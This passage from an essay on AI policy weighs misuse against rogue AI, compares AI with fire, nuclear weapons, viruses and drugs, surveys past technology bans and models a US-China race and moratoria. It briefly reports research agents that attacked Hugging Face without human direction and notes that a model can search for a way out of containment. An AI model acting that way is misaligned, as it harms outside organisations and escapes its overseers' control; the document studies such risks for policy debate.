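Criminals and spies, meanwhile, misuse AI deliberately. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent criminals about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants were AI-generated copies of colleagues. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese government had used Claude to attack about thirty organizations. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and the hackers broke into a few of the organizations. The fraud and the hacking each probably did more harm than both of the July incidents.

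In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argue that anything a rogue AI might do is far more likely to be done much earlier by a "rogue human" with an AI's help. They were responding to a 2023 statement, signed by the heads of several AI companies, that called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority.

People who locate the danger in misuse have been broadly right about hacking. A person who can direct an AI system can do at least as much with it as the system would do alone, and many people want to steal money or secrets. The argument is weaker for extinction, because hardly anyone wants to bring it about, and a superintelligence with the wrong goal could cause it without aiming to, if people were in the way of that goal. So misuse may account for most of the harm AI does in a typical year but much less of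 the risk of human extinction.

The two dangers also overlap. A persistent model that is good at breaking into computers is useful to a thief, and the same traits made OpenAI's agents dangerous when nobody was directing them. AISI concluded from its own incident that harm may come from capable agents inside research organizations as well as from people who misuse models on the market. Checking customers' identities guards against misuse by customers, but not against an agent that is still in the laboratory.

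### Bombs, viruses and medicines

Fire is one of 55 comparisons for AI that Matthijs Maas collected in *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* (2023), where he noted what each brings to a policymaker's attention. He groups fire with electricity and the internal combustion engine, as technologies that make many other things possible. People who think of AI this way tend to ask who gets access to it and how it affects inequality. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor prefer the comparison to electricity and call AI a "normal" technology. They say this doesn't understate its impact, in a passage quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2025).

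The comparison with nuclear weapons draws attention to rivalry between states and the spread of the technology. It suggests controlling scarce materials and negotiating treaties, and chips are scarce enough to make the parallel useful. But it can just as easily start a race, since a government that thinks of AI as the next atomic bomb will want it first. It also leaves out benefits that AI has and bombs don't, such as translation and help with drug design.

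Tegmark likes to compare AI with biology, where governments banned the weapons and kept the science. However well that ban has worked, the comparison has a problem. Tegmark thinks biological weapons are rare in large part because people are disgusted by their purpose, which is to kill. Disgust is harder to arouse against superintelligence, which people would build in the hope of curing diseases.

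Research on dangerous viruses is closer to what happened in July 2026. In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer, died of smallpox she caught at the University of Birmingham's medical school, where a laboratory was studying the virus. The last natural case had occurred in Somalia the year before. The scientists were trying to protect people from such viruses, much as OpenAI and AISI were trying to find out how dangerous their models were. The comparison suggests limiting research to a few secure laboratories and not doing some experiments at all, although an AI model can search for a way out and a virus can't.

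A gentler rule, modeled on drug law, would require a company to show that its product is safe before selling it. Both Tegmark and Hassabis have proposed versions of this for AI. The public keeps the benefits, and the manufacturer pays for the evidence. However, drug law lets a company make a new compound and try it on a few volunteers, because a bad drug harms only the people who take it. A superintelligence might do its damage during the trial. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran mostly on a research model that OpenAI never meant to sell, so a rule about sales wouldn't have applied to them. Maas reports that laws treating AI as a product have been criticized for the same reason, because they miss risks that arise during development.

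None of these comparisons can settle what to do about AI. Maas thinks a metaphor can't strictly be wrong, only more or less suited to a purpose. He warns that choosing one metaphor hides the others, and that a comparison may suggest that a technology has traits it doesn't. He also cites a 2011 experiment in which people who read about crime as a "beast" recommended tougher policing more often than people who read about it as a "virus", though most of the second group still chose policing.

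An analogy can refute a general rule. Fire is a counterexample to the claim that people should give up any technology that kills, and smallpox is a counterexample to the claim that the law should never restrict a technology before its user has done wrong. But to judge whether superintelligence would be more like fire or smallpox, we have to look at AI itself.

### Whether Tegmark changed his mind

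By October 2025, the man who had asked people whether they were for or against fire was asking governments to ban superintelligence. In The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence*, he said that most people want AI tools, but that companies were trying to build a new, smarter species. He added that people can keep tigers in zoos because they are smarter than tigers, not because they are stronger.

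He has been consistent on the main point. In 2018 he already wanted a treaty against some AI weapons while the rest of the field continued. Allowing AI tools while forbidding superintelligence applies the same idea.

Tegmark's views did change in two ways. In 2018 he hoped that enough safety engineering would let people get superintelligence right the first time, and he now wants nobody to try without scientific consensus and public support. He also used to describe superintelligence as a technology like fire, only far more powerful. In 2025 he urged people to think of it as a new robot species rather than "just a new technology like the internet". Narayanan and Kapoor object to treating AI as a separate species. If they are right, Tegmark's earlier comparison to fire would still apply to superintelligence.

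His argument about tigers also relies on an analogy. Tigers didn't design human beings, train them, or test them before releasing them, so people have means of controlling AI that tigers never had over people. How well those means work is an empirical question, and the July incidents are discouraging evidence for the models of 2026.

His category of tools is also hard to apply. He told The World that AI tools are things "that — by definition — we can control", but a regulator can't use that definition to determine which models qualify. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public as a tool. A law that permits tools and forbids superintelligence would need a test for control that a company could fail.

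### Who gets to be the fire brigade

Lazar and colleagues raise a different worry about warnings like these. They argue that the history of technology shows the greatest risks come from people who use their control of a technology to gather power and wealth. The executives who signed the 2023 statement were well placed to do that, and the regulations they proposed would have strengthened their position. Lazar and colleagues warn readers about any Prometheus who hopes to make money from the gift of fire and also wants the public to rely on him as a firefighter.

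Tegmark, arguing from the other side, offers some evidence for this. He says he has known the heads of the big AI companies for years, and that in private they usually tell him superintelligence is more or less inevitable and "so dangerous that only I can do it safely". An executive who believes this can be sincere about the danger and still end up with enormous power. Hugging Face had trouble finding a model to defend itself with, which is a small example of depending on companies that decide who may use the best tools.

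A self-interested warning can still be true, as it was when Nicholas Barbon told Londoners that timber houses burn. A remedy deserves more suspicion when it requires no sacrifice from the person proposing it. A licensing system that only the largest companies can afford would protect them from competitors, and so might a pacing agreement that the leading developers write among themselves. A ban on superintelligence is harder to explain as self-interest when an AI company proposes it, because the company would lose its most valuable project. But a ban would still give someone the power to enforce it, and under MIRI's draft treaty that power would belong mainly to two governments.

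Lazar and colleagues weren't defending superintelligence either. They wrote that if the signers really believed AI systems might soon wipe everyone out, they should shut down their data centers at once and hand everything over to governments. They also asked whether a democratic majority anywhere wanted such systems built.

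## Whether dangerous technologies have been given up before

Scientists and governments have given up dangerous technologies several times, though usually for a short period or when a substitute was available. People who want to halt superintelligence cite these cases against the inevitability argument. Their opponents cite many of the same cases, because somebody often cheated.

### Pauses in biology

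In the summer of 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a class that she planned to put genes from a tumor virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, contacted Berg to insist that the experiment stop, as Yi (2025) recounts in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. Mertz dropped it. Within two years other researchers had found an easy way to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA.

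In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, and the other joined genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria copy. *Trust in Science*, an article on gene editing, quotes the scientists' worry about new DNA "whose biological properties cannot be completely predicted in advance".

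 The letter also advised caution with DNA from animal cells in general.

Nobody inspected laboratories to check that they had stopped, but the seven-month pause was "universally observed", according to Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference center in California, and agreed, with some dissent, to resume the work under strict rules. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in 1976 that matched each type of experiment to a level of precaution, up to airlocks and showers on the way out. The NIH paid for most of the research and could withhold money from anyone who ignored the rules, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The NIH began relaxing the rules in 1978. Berg writes that scientists have since done hundreds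 of millions of these experiments with no documented harm to public health.

Yi's account of what happened once there was money to make is less flattering. Stanford applied for a patent on the technique in November 1974, during the pause, on behalf of two scientists who had signed Berg's letter. In early 1977, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, was racing to clone the insulin gene and used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. The team discovered the breach on February 4, kept working with the clones, and eventually destroyed them. An observer in a neighboring laboratory wrote that "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". Biologists kept a voluntary pause while products were years away, but two years later some of them broke much milder rules when a product was close, which is the position AI companies are in today.

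The American government imposed a different kind of pause in October 2014, when it stopped funding experiments that might make the viruses behind influenza, SARS and MERS deadlier or easier to catch. Supporters of the experiments hoped to learn which natural strains could start a pandemic. The pause initially stopped 21 projects, and officials later exempted ten of them. In December 2017 the government replaced it with a review of each risky proposal. The pause applied only to government funding, so it did not restrict research paid for by private or foreign funders. The NIH decided that the pause did not cover a project it funded on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan, but critics later argued that the project should have been included.

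A more recent call for restraint concerns "mirror" bacteria, which nobody has made yet. Proteins and DNA could each exist in a left-handed or right-handed form, like gloves, and all known life uses the same form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In a December 2024 article in *Science*, 38 scientists warned that immune systems might fail to recognize such a bacterium and that it could spread through people, animals and plants. They thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away and asked researchers not to create one unless strong evidence showed that it would be safe. One of them, Kate Adamala, had been trying to build a mirror cell and gave it up.

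The effort to prevent mirror life resembles a ban on superintelligence more closely than the other cases do, because the scientists want to stop a creation that might be impossible to recall while continuing useful related research, such as work on mirror molecules for drugs. But it is too early to know whether the restraint will last, and hardly anyone loses money by it.

### Weapons

President Richard Nixon gave up America's biological weapons in 1969. Germs act slowly and can spread to the attacker's own side, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter its enemies. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling these weapons. Nearly every country has joined, but the treaty has no formal system for verifying compliance.

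The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention just as it was beginning a massive expansion of its biological weapons program, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts five military sites and nearly 50 other institutes and factories, which operated under the cover of civilian bodies such as the health ministry and a supposed drug company called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, which Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat. Western governments had suspicions, but they learned the scale of the program only after a senior Biopreparat scientist defected in 1989.

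A government thus hid a program that employed tens of thousands of people for well over a decade. The encyclopedia entry *Biological Weapons Convention* notes that Iraq broke the convention too. Most members have probably complied, though perhaps partly because they had little use for the weapons.

Nuclear weapons were far more valuable to the countries that had them. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States offered to give up its bombs once an international agency controlled all dangerous atomic work, but the Soviet Union refused. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues from this episode that a new technology can briefly make ambitious proposals possible, but that rivals are unlikely to accept a plan that locks in one country's lead.

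In 1946, the US Atomic Energy Act made certain information about atomic energy secret from the moment anyone produced it. Scher and colleagues cite this "born secret" rule as a precedent for the research limits in their draft treaty. It is a weak precedent for stopping research, because the American government continued the research itself and the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb three years later.

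Governments had more success in limiting how many countries got the bomb. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and inspectors check that they don't divert uranium or plutonium from civilian plants. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the ones they inherited from the Soviet Union. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000. But Iraq and Libya ran secret nuclear weapons programs while they were members of the treaty, North Korea left it and tested a bomb in 2006, and India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

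### Clones, edited babies and spray cans

Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997. Dozens of countries then banned human cloning, but the United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration, and the United States still has no federal law against the practice. As far as anyone knows, nobody has cloned a person. The technical barriers have fallen, since a laboratory in Shanghai produced cloned monkeys by the same general method in 2018.

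Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, finds it notable that countries barely pursue human cloning or genetic enhancement, although either might make them more competitive and no formal agreement binds them all. However, the competitive advantage is doubtful. A cloned genius would take at least twenty years to become useful and might not choose work that makes the country more competitive.

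One scientist did break the restraint on heritable gene editing, which changes DNA that a child can pass on. In November 2018 He Jiankui announced in Hong Kong that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to resist HIV. A third child was born later. Chinese rules already forbade implanting edited embryos but set no clear criminal penalty, so a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison for practicing medicine illegally. China then made implanting edited embryos a specific crime. His punishment probably deterred others, and the harm was confined to three children and their families. A government can rely on punishing violations afterwards when a single violation does so little damage.

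The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is probably the most successful of these agreements. It restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which people used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and which destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Governments first agreed to halve production and later to end almost all of it, by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in poorer ones. Every member of the United Nations joined. Rich countries helped poorer ones pay for the change, and members restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

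Scientists can also check compliance by measuring the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, and in 2019 they traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and the emissions fell. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the protocol among the precedents for a global halt to dangerous AI, though it says none is perfect. CFCs were much easier to give up than AI would be, because chemical companies could sell substitutes that cooled refrigerators just as well.

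| Case | What people gave up | Value | Who agreed | How others checked | How long | Who broke it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Two kinds of experiment | High, but years away | Biologists, informally | No inspections | July 1974 to February 1975 | Nobody known; one team broke the later rules |
| Biological weapons | Making and storing them | Low for nuclear powers | Nearly every country | No formal system | Since 1975 | Soviet Union, Iraq |
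| Human cloning and heritable editing | Births, but not all laboratory work | Uncertain | Dozens of countries, separately | Medical oversight and publicity | Since the late 1990s | He Jiankui |
| CFCs | Nearly all production | High, but replaceable | Every UN member | Official reports and air samples | Since 1989 | Producers in eastern China |
| Nuclear weapons | Acquiring them, for most countries | Very high | Nearly every country | Inspections of nuclear material | Since 1970 | Iraq, Libya, North Korea |
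| Risky virus research | Federal money for some experiments | Disputed | US government | Control of grants | October 2014 to December 2017 | Disputed |
| Mirror life | Creating mirror organisms | Low so far | 38 scientists at first | No formal system | Since December 2024 | Nobody known |

### Larger surveys

The technology writer Kevin Kelly, whose evidence for inevitability appeared earlier, looked for every large-scale prohibition of a technology in the last thousand years. He counted official bans by a nation, culture or religious group, but not those by individuals or small localities. *The Futility of Prohibition*, his article in The Technium, reports about 40. Ming China kept its exploration ships at home for three centuries, but few bans lasted that long, and recent ones were shorter. Kelly concludes that prohibitions "are in effect postponements."

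Part of this result arises because his chart includes only bans that have ended. A ban that began thirty years before he made the chart can appear on it only if it lasted less than thirty years. Suppose that bans have always lasted anywhere from zero to a hundred years, with every length equally likely. Those that began more than a century ago would have lasted fifty years on average. Those that began thirty years ago and have already ended would average fifteen. Bans would seem to be getting shorter even though nothing had changed. The Biological Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol can't appear on such a chart because both are still in force.

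Kelly also concedes that it is much harder to say whether bans worked while they lasted. Most of the bans he discusses were local, so a trader could bring the technology back from somewhere else. These bans are therefore weak evidence about how a worldwide ban would work.

Matthijs Maas, who collected the metaphors for AI discussed in the previous section, also looked for technologies that people delayed or never built. In a LessWrong comment, he counted about 160 candidate cases and said that many still needed investigation. He used his own judgment to rate how strong the restraint was in each case and how well it would transfer to advanced AI. *Paths Untaken* (2022), his Verfassungsblog summary of the project, includes radiological weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft, a Soviet version of the internet, and a bomb that the physicist Edward Teller planned with 670,000 times the yield of the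 Hiroshima bomb. It also includes a ten-year American military program to build "machines that think"; in the early 1990s, the program's money went to more practical computing.

These cases are evidence against the idea that people build every powerful technology they can imagine, but weaker evidence that people will give one up because it is dangerous. Officials dropped nuclear aircraft partly because of their cost, and rival bureaucracies delayed some of the other projects. Maas acknowledges that concern about risk, treaties or public opinion was decisive in only a few cases. The details can also be unreliable. Maas says Japan's ban on firearms lasted 250 years and Kelly says it lasted a century, but Japanese farmers kept guns throughout to scare animals off their crops.

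Grace's shorter list includes only technologies that she thinks are valuable and that people slowed for reasons of safety or ethics. It has about ten entries, including nuclear power, genetically modified food and geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate). In another example, American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. She describes the entries as guesses. The list shows that restraint is fairly common and that it can be a mistake.

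AI Impacts, a research group that Grace co-founded, tries to do this more carefully in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. The project looks for cases where somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm that would mostly fall on others. Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at the group, studied three such cases. The group's *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives rough estimates of what people gave up.

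- Geoengineering could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century.
- Nuclear power could have saved some countries $1 billion to $10 billion and between 1,000 and 10,000 lives a year.
- Deliberately infecting volunteers to test Covid vaccines sooner could have been worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion and saved 100,000 to a million lives.

The sums are enormous, but it isn't clear that anyone could have collected them. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* calls this the biggest reason for doubt. Pfizer, for example, might have saved many lives by testing its vaccine faster without selling many more doses, whereas an AI company can charge its customers directly.

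The case studies explain how restraint can survive without a treaty. Regulators are blamed for approving a product that causes a disaster, but seldom for blocking a useful one. Scientists can also shun a subject, as they did with geoengineering. That taboo broke in 2006, when the editor of a major climate journal defied it, and within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold. Restraint can reinforce itself too. Once countries built fewer reactors, engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply, so reactors stayed expensive. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* uses American nuclear power to show that one industry can stall while the rest of society keeps developing. No American reactor begun after 1978 entered service until 2023.

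### What the lists leave out

Abandoned technologies leave few traces, so weapons that were never built are much less well known than the hydrogen bomb. Maas argues that historians therefore undercount cases of restraint, and tend to assume afterwards that an abandoned technology would never have worked. That is surely true of some cases. But Maas, Grace and AI Impacts all looked for technologies that people hadn't pursued, so their lists can't show how often attempts at restraint fail.

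Attempts to restrict the spread of encryption failed. Encryption is one of the four technologies that RAND compares with AI, and *Restricting dangerous research* includes it in a review of past limits on science. During the Cold War the American government treated strong encryption as a weapon and restricted its export. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program that soon spread abroad, and supporters later printed its code in a book, which they could export legally. By 2000 the government had dropped most of the restrictions. They failed because anyone with an ordinary computer could use encryption, and it required nothing scarce that the government could control.

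Most of the lasting bans also allowed research to continue. The Biological Weapons Convention allows defensive research on the germs it bans as weapons, the Montreal Protocol didn't restrict chemistry, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty promises its members access to peaceful nuclear technology. The two formal pauses on experiments lasted seven months and about three years. The informal taboo on geoengineering lasted longer. A cap on the size of training runs would resemble the successful bans because it would restrict making a particular product. There is much less precedent for a long ban on research into better training methods, which MIRI's draft treaty would also impose.

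A ban that came too late would also be harder to verify for AI than for nuclear weapons. South Africa could take its bombs apart, and inspectors could later examine its nuclear material. But a trained model is a file that can be copied, and *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that it is prohibitively difficult to verify that every copy of a dangerous model is gone. A ban on superintelligence would therefore have to start before anyone had trained a system that could be turned into a superintelligence.

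### What lasting restraint had in common

When a decision to give up a technology lasted, people could usually do without it. The superpowers had nuclear weapons when they agreed to give up biological ones, and CFCs had substitutes. Narrower AI tools might be a substitute for superintelligence if they could deliver most of its benefits, but as described earlier, this is disputed. Nobody knows yet, so superintelligence meets this condition only in part.

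Somebody also controlled a scarce input that the work required. Bomb makers need enriched uranium or plutonium, and American biologists needed grants. Superintelligence meets this condition fairly well for now because building it requires scarce chips.

Past bans worked only when violations could be detected. Chemists could find CFC-11 in the air, but the Soviet germ weapons program stayed hidden because the Biological Weapons Convention gave nobody the right to inspect. Detecting a secret AI project would depend on verification methods that governments have barely tested.

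The people making the decision usually took the harm seriously. By the time governments negotiated over nuclear weapons and CFCs, they had seen Hiroshima and the ozone hole. Superintelligence has not killed anyone, but many of the people building AI say it might kill everyone, a graver warning than most CFC makers would have given about their product. This condition is partly met for superintelligence, and another incident like the attack on Hugging Face could lead decision-makers to take the harm more seriously.

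The remaining condition is that a few violations must be tolerable, and superintelligence clearly fails it. The ozone layer could survive some illegal factories, and the world has so far survived nine nuclear powers. Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programs that countries started or considered. If we take 35 as the total, about 74 percent ended without the country having the bomb today. Suppose five developers could build superintelligence and each had an independent 74 percent chance of holding back. The chance that all five did so would be 0.74^5, or about 22 percent. For a 90 percent chance, each would need to be about 98 percent reliable. The developers' choices wouldn't be fully independent, since a good treaty would restrain them all together, but the rate of restraint seen with nuclear weapons would be far too low for superintelligence.

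Superintelligence meets one of these five conditions fairly well, meets two in part and fails one. Whether it meets the fifth, visibility, is an open question. Maas thinks restraint was easier where a technology took many years of work to earn any money, where one institution controlled it, or where the public disliked it. He finds these features weak or missing in AI. Companies, for example, already earn money from each step toward superintelligence.

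A reader commenting on *Efficacy of AI activism*, an essay about protests against past technologies, objects that none of those protesters faced companies willing to spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying, and that policymakers didn't see the technologies as uniquely important to competitiveness. The commenter thinks AI is more like the railroads. Someone who expects superintelligence to cure diseases, run factories and win wars will value it far more than refrigerants or even reactors.

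People who favor a halt reply that this value exists only if the builders keep control. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, a supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, argues that nobody can enjoy the benefits of a machine that kills everyone.

The reply is sound, but it depends on what the builders believe. Suppose a builder gives superintelligence a chance *p* of destroying something worth *L* to them, and otherwise expects to gain *G*. Building it looks worthwhile if

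(1 − *p*)*G* > *pL*.

If *p* is 25 percent, *G* has to be more than a third of *L*. Many people would refuse to bet everything they have on those terms, but some ambitious people would accept. During the Second World War, physicists on the Manhattan Project considered whether an atomic explosion could set the atmosphere on fire. They went ahead after calculating that it couldn't, but nobody has a comparable calculation for superintelligence.

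The formula also assumes that a builder who refuses avoids the danger, which is false if a rival goes ahead. The biologists of 1974 didn't have this problem because they could expect their colleagues to stop too.

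## Whether rivals would also stop

American politicians who oppose a halt to AI development expect China to carry on, and Chinese commentators suspect that Americans want a slowdown mainly to stay ahead. A country that stopped alone might lose its lead and delay superintelligence only briefly. Two countries might do better by stopping together, but only if each fears superintelligence enough and believes the other will stop.

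### How much delay one actor could buy

If the leading developer stops, the runner-up eventually reaches the point where the leader would have been, so the delay is roughly as long as the runner-up's lag. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures this lag for open-weight models, which anyone can download. He takes a model's score on an index of AI abilities and looks for the first day a company was selling a proprietary model that scored as high.

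On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its parameters came out on November 4, but the lag grows every day until somebody releases a better model.

If Anthropic had stopped permanently on December 3, its nearest competitor could hardly have been more than about three months behind, because a model that anyone can download was that close. A halt by one company would therefore gain very little time. A halt by every American company might gain somewhat more, because the developers left to catch up would be mostly Chinese.

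Other estimates of the lag are a little longer. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts it at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds a larger gap in hacking skills, which matter more to a military rival than most others. All these figures depend on the choice of tests. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against using a single set of benchmarks to compare models from different years, because each benchmark reflects the period when it was designed. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, so the true lag could be longer.

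These figures also describe followers that can learn from the products of a leader that is still advancing. One way is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A developer might send a leading model a million difficult questions and train its own model to give similar answers. This takes far fewer resources than discovering from scratch how to produce such answers.

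Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, has accused Chinese organizations of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents that found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' outputs. It is unclear how much of China's progress depends on this practice, known as distillation.

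The answer affects how long an American halt could delay AI progress. Suppose Chinese developers are six months behind. If they kept up their present speed without new American models to learn from, the halt would delay progress by six months. If they instead slowed to half that speed after catching up, they would reach today's American level in six months, then take another 24 months to make the progress that American companies would have made in their next 12. The total would be 30 months instead of 12, a delay of 18 months. So the more Chinese progress depends on distillation, the longer the delay from an American halt would be.

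A unilateral stop seems much more likely to delay superintelligence by months or perhaps a couple of years than by decades, though these numbers are invented. That delay could be valuable if alignment needs only another year of work, but if it needs twenty, the stop would mostly change who builds superintelligence first.

### A race between two countries

Suppose two countries can each either build superintelligence or stop, and neither can see what the other has chosen. Winning alone is worth 100 to a country, losing is worth 0, and both stopping is worth 50 to each. A catastrophe is a loss of 400 for each. If both build, each wins half the time. These numbers are illustrative.

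Suppose first that the chance of catastrophe is 5 percent if one country builds and 10 percent if both race, because countries in a race take less care. A country that builds alone can expect 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 400 = 75. If both race, each can expect 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 400 = 5. A country that stops alone gains nothing and still faces the 5 percent risk, so it can expect −0.05 × 400 = −20. The table compares these payoffs with those for risks of 15 and 20 percent.

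| Chance of catastrophe (one builds / both race) | A country's choice | Payoff if the other stops | Payoff if the other builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% / 10% | Stop | 50 | −20 |
| 5% / 10% | Build | 75 | 5 |
| 15% / 20% | Stop | 50 | −60 |
| 15% / 20% | Build | 25 | −40 |

At the lower risk, each country does better by building, whatever the other does. Both therefore build and get 5 each, although each would have got 50 if both had stopped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A treaty that relied on promises would fail here, because each country would gain 25 by breaking its word. If breaking the treaty carried a penalty greater than 25, such as sanctions, both would do better to keep it.

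At the higher risk, a country does best to stop if the other stops, because 50 is better than 25. But if the other builds, building is still the less terrible choice. Two countries in this position could settle into either a lasting halt or a race, depending on what each expects the other to do. A country should stop if it thinks the other is more than 44 percent likely to stop, so it needs some evidence that the other will stop, but not certainty.

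A country is no longer tempted to build while the other stops once the risk from a single builder passes 10 percent. That threshold depends heavily on how bad a catastrophe would be. If the harm were 4,000 instead of 400, the threshold would fall to about 1.2 percent. Someone who thinks superintelligence could end humanity might consider even 4,000 far too low.

The two governments may also disagree about the danger. Suppose one believes the lower risks and the other believes the higher ones. The confident government will build whatever the other does. The frightened one can predict this and will build too, because it expects to lose 40 by racing and 60 by standing aside. A treaty may therefore have to wait until evidence persuades both governments to take the danger seriously.

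### When a moratorium would be in both countries' interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) develop this kind of reasoning in more detail in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. Most of the seven coauthors are philosophers, and two belong to the Future of Life Institute, which published the Statement on Superintelligence. They want to show that a moratorium can serve a country's selfish interests, so it doesn't have to depend on governments being generous.

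In Roussel and colleagues' model, each of two countries either races or pauses. A country that wins safely gets 1, and the loser gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If *W* is 1, the loser gets nothing. A country that races moves faster, but if it wins, there is a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe in which both countries lose *C*. The 15 percent is based on surveys of AI researchers. A country that pauses takes every precaution, so there is no risk of catastrophe if it wins.

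The countries may also differ in ability. *P* is the chance that a particular country wins when both make the same choice, and is one half if they are equal. The model has a measure of technological uncertainty too, written *σ*. When *σ* is small, a slight lead almost guarantees victory, so cutting corners on safety gains a country a lot. With *s* = 0.85 for the chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe, the advantage from racing is *B* = (1 − *s*)/*σ*. A country should pause, provided its rival does, if

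*C* ≥ [*W*/(1 − *s*)] × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × (1 − *P*) − 1.

It should pause even if its rival races if

*C* ≥ [*sW*/(1 − *s*)] × (e^*B* − 1) × (1 − *P*) − 1.

For equal rivals with *W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1, the formulas give thresholds for *C* of about 1.6 and 8.9. Below 1.6, both countries race, which Roussel and colleagues call "Preemption". Between 1.6 and 8.9, either a mutual pause or a race can last ("Trust"). Above 8.9, only a mutual pause can last ("Safe Harmony"). In the two-country example, a catastrophe was four times as bad as winning was good, so *C* = 4, which is well inside the range where the outcome depends on trust.

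If the losing country still gets 30 percent of what the winner gets, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. Governments could therefore make a pause more attractive by credibly promising to share the benefits of superintelligence. Greater uncertainty about who would win also makes a pause more attractive. With *σ* = 0.2 and the winner again taking everything, the thresholds are about 0.8 and 2.2.

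A clear lead makes the leader more willing to pause, because it will probably win anyway, and the laggard less willing, because taking risks may be its best chance. If the leader would win 80 percent of the time when both countries make the same choice, a mutual pause requires *C* to be at least about 3.1, up from 1.6. In a narrow band just below 3.1, the leader pauses and the laggard races, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". But above 3.1 a race is no longer stable, so a clear lead makes a pause more secure than equality does if both countries are frightened enough.

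These results depend on what a "pause" means. Under the formulas, if both countries pause, one of them still wins the race and builds superintelligence safely. A country that pauses while an equal rival races still wins about 18 percent of the time, which would be impossible if it had stopped. Pausing is thus closer to very careful development than to the kind of moratorium MIRI wants.

Suppose that a country which stops gives up any chance of winning while its rival builds, and that a mutual halt is still worth 0.5 to each country. A mutual halt can then last if *C* is above about 2.3, but a race can also last, however large *C* is. This is because, in this model, a country that joins a rival already in the race gains some chance of winning without increasing the risk of catastrophe. "Safe Harmony" therefore disappears, and even two governments that greatly fear catastrophe would need to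 trust each other. "Safe Harmony" could return if a second racer made catastrophe much more likely. In the two-country example, stopping becomes the best choice whatever the other country does if a second racer raises the risk from 15 percent to 25 percent.

Governments' beliefs about *C* may matter more than its true value. Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control has been rising, and cite opinion polls, statements by researchers and the international summits on AI safety that began in Britain in 2023. Most of this evidence comes from Western countries, although China signed the declaration at the British summit. Some of it is also out of date. The paper counts President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety as a sign of growing concern, but Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. The incidents of July 2026, which came after the paper, are probably better evidence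 for its argument.

Roussel and colleagues also admit that they treat a country as a single rational actor. A real president may care more about the next election than the next century. They consider only two countries and a single decision, and they expect that adding more countries would make a moratorium harder to sustain. The model ends once one side builds superintelligence, although the other side might still build its own.

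### The case against stopping first

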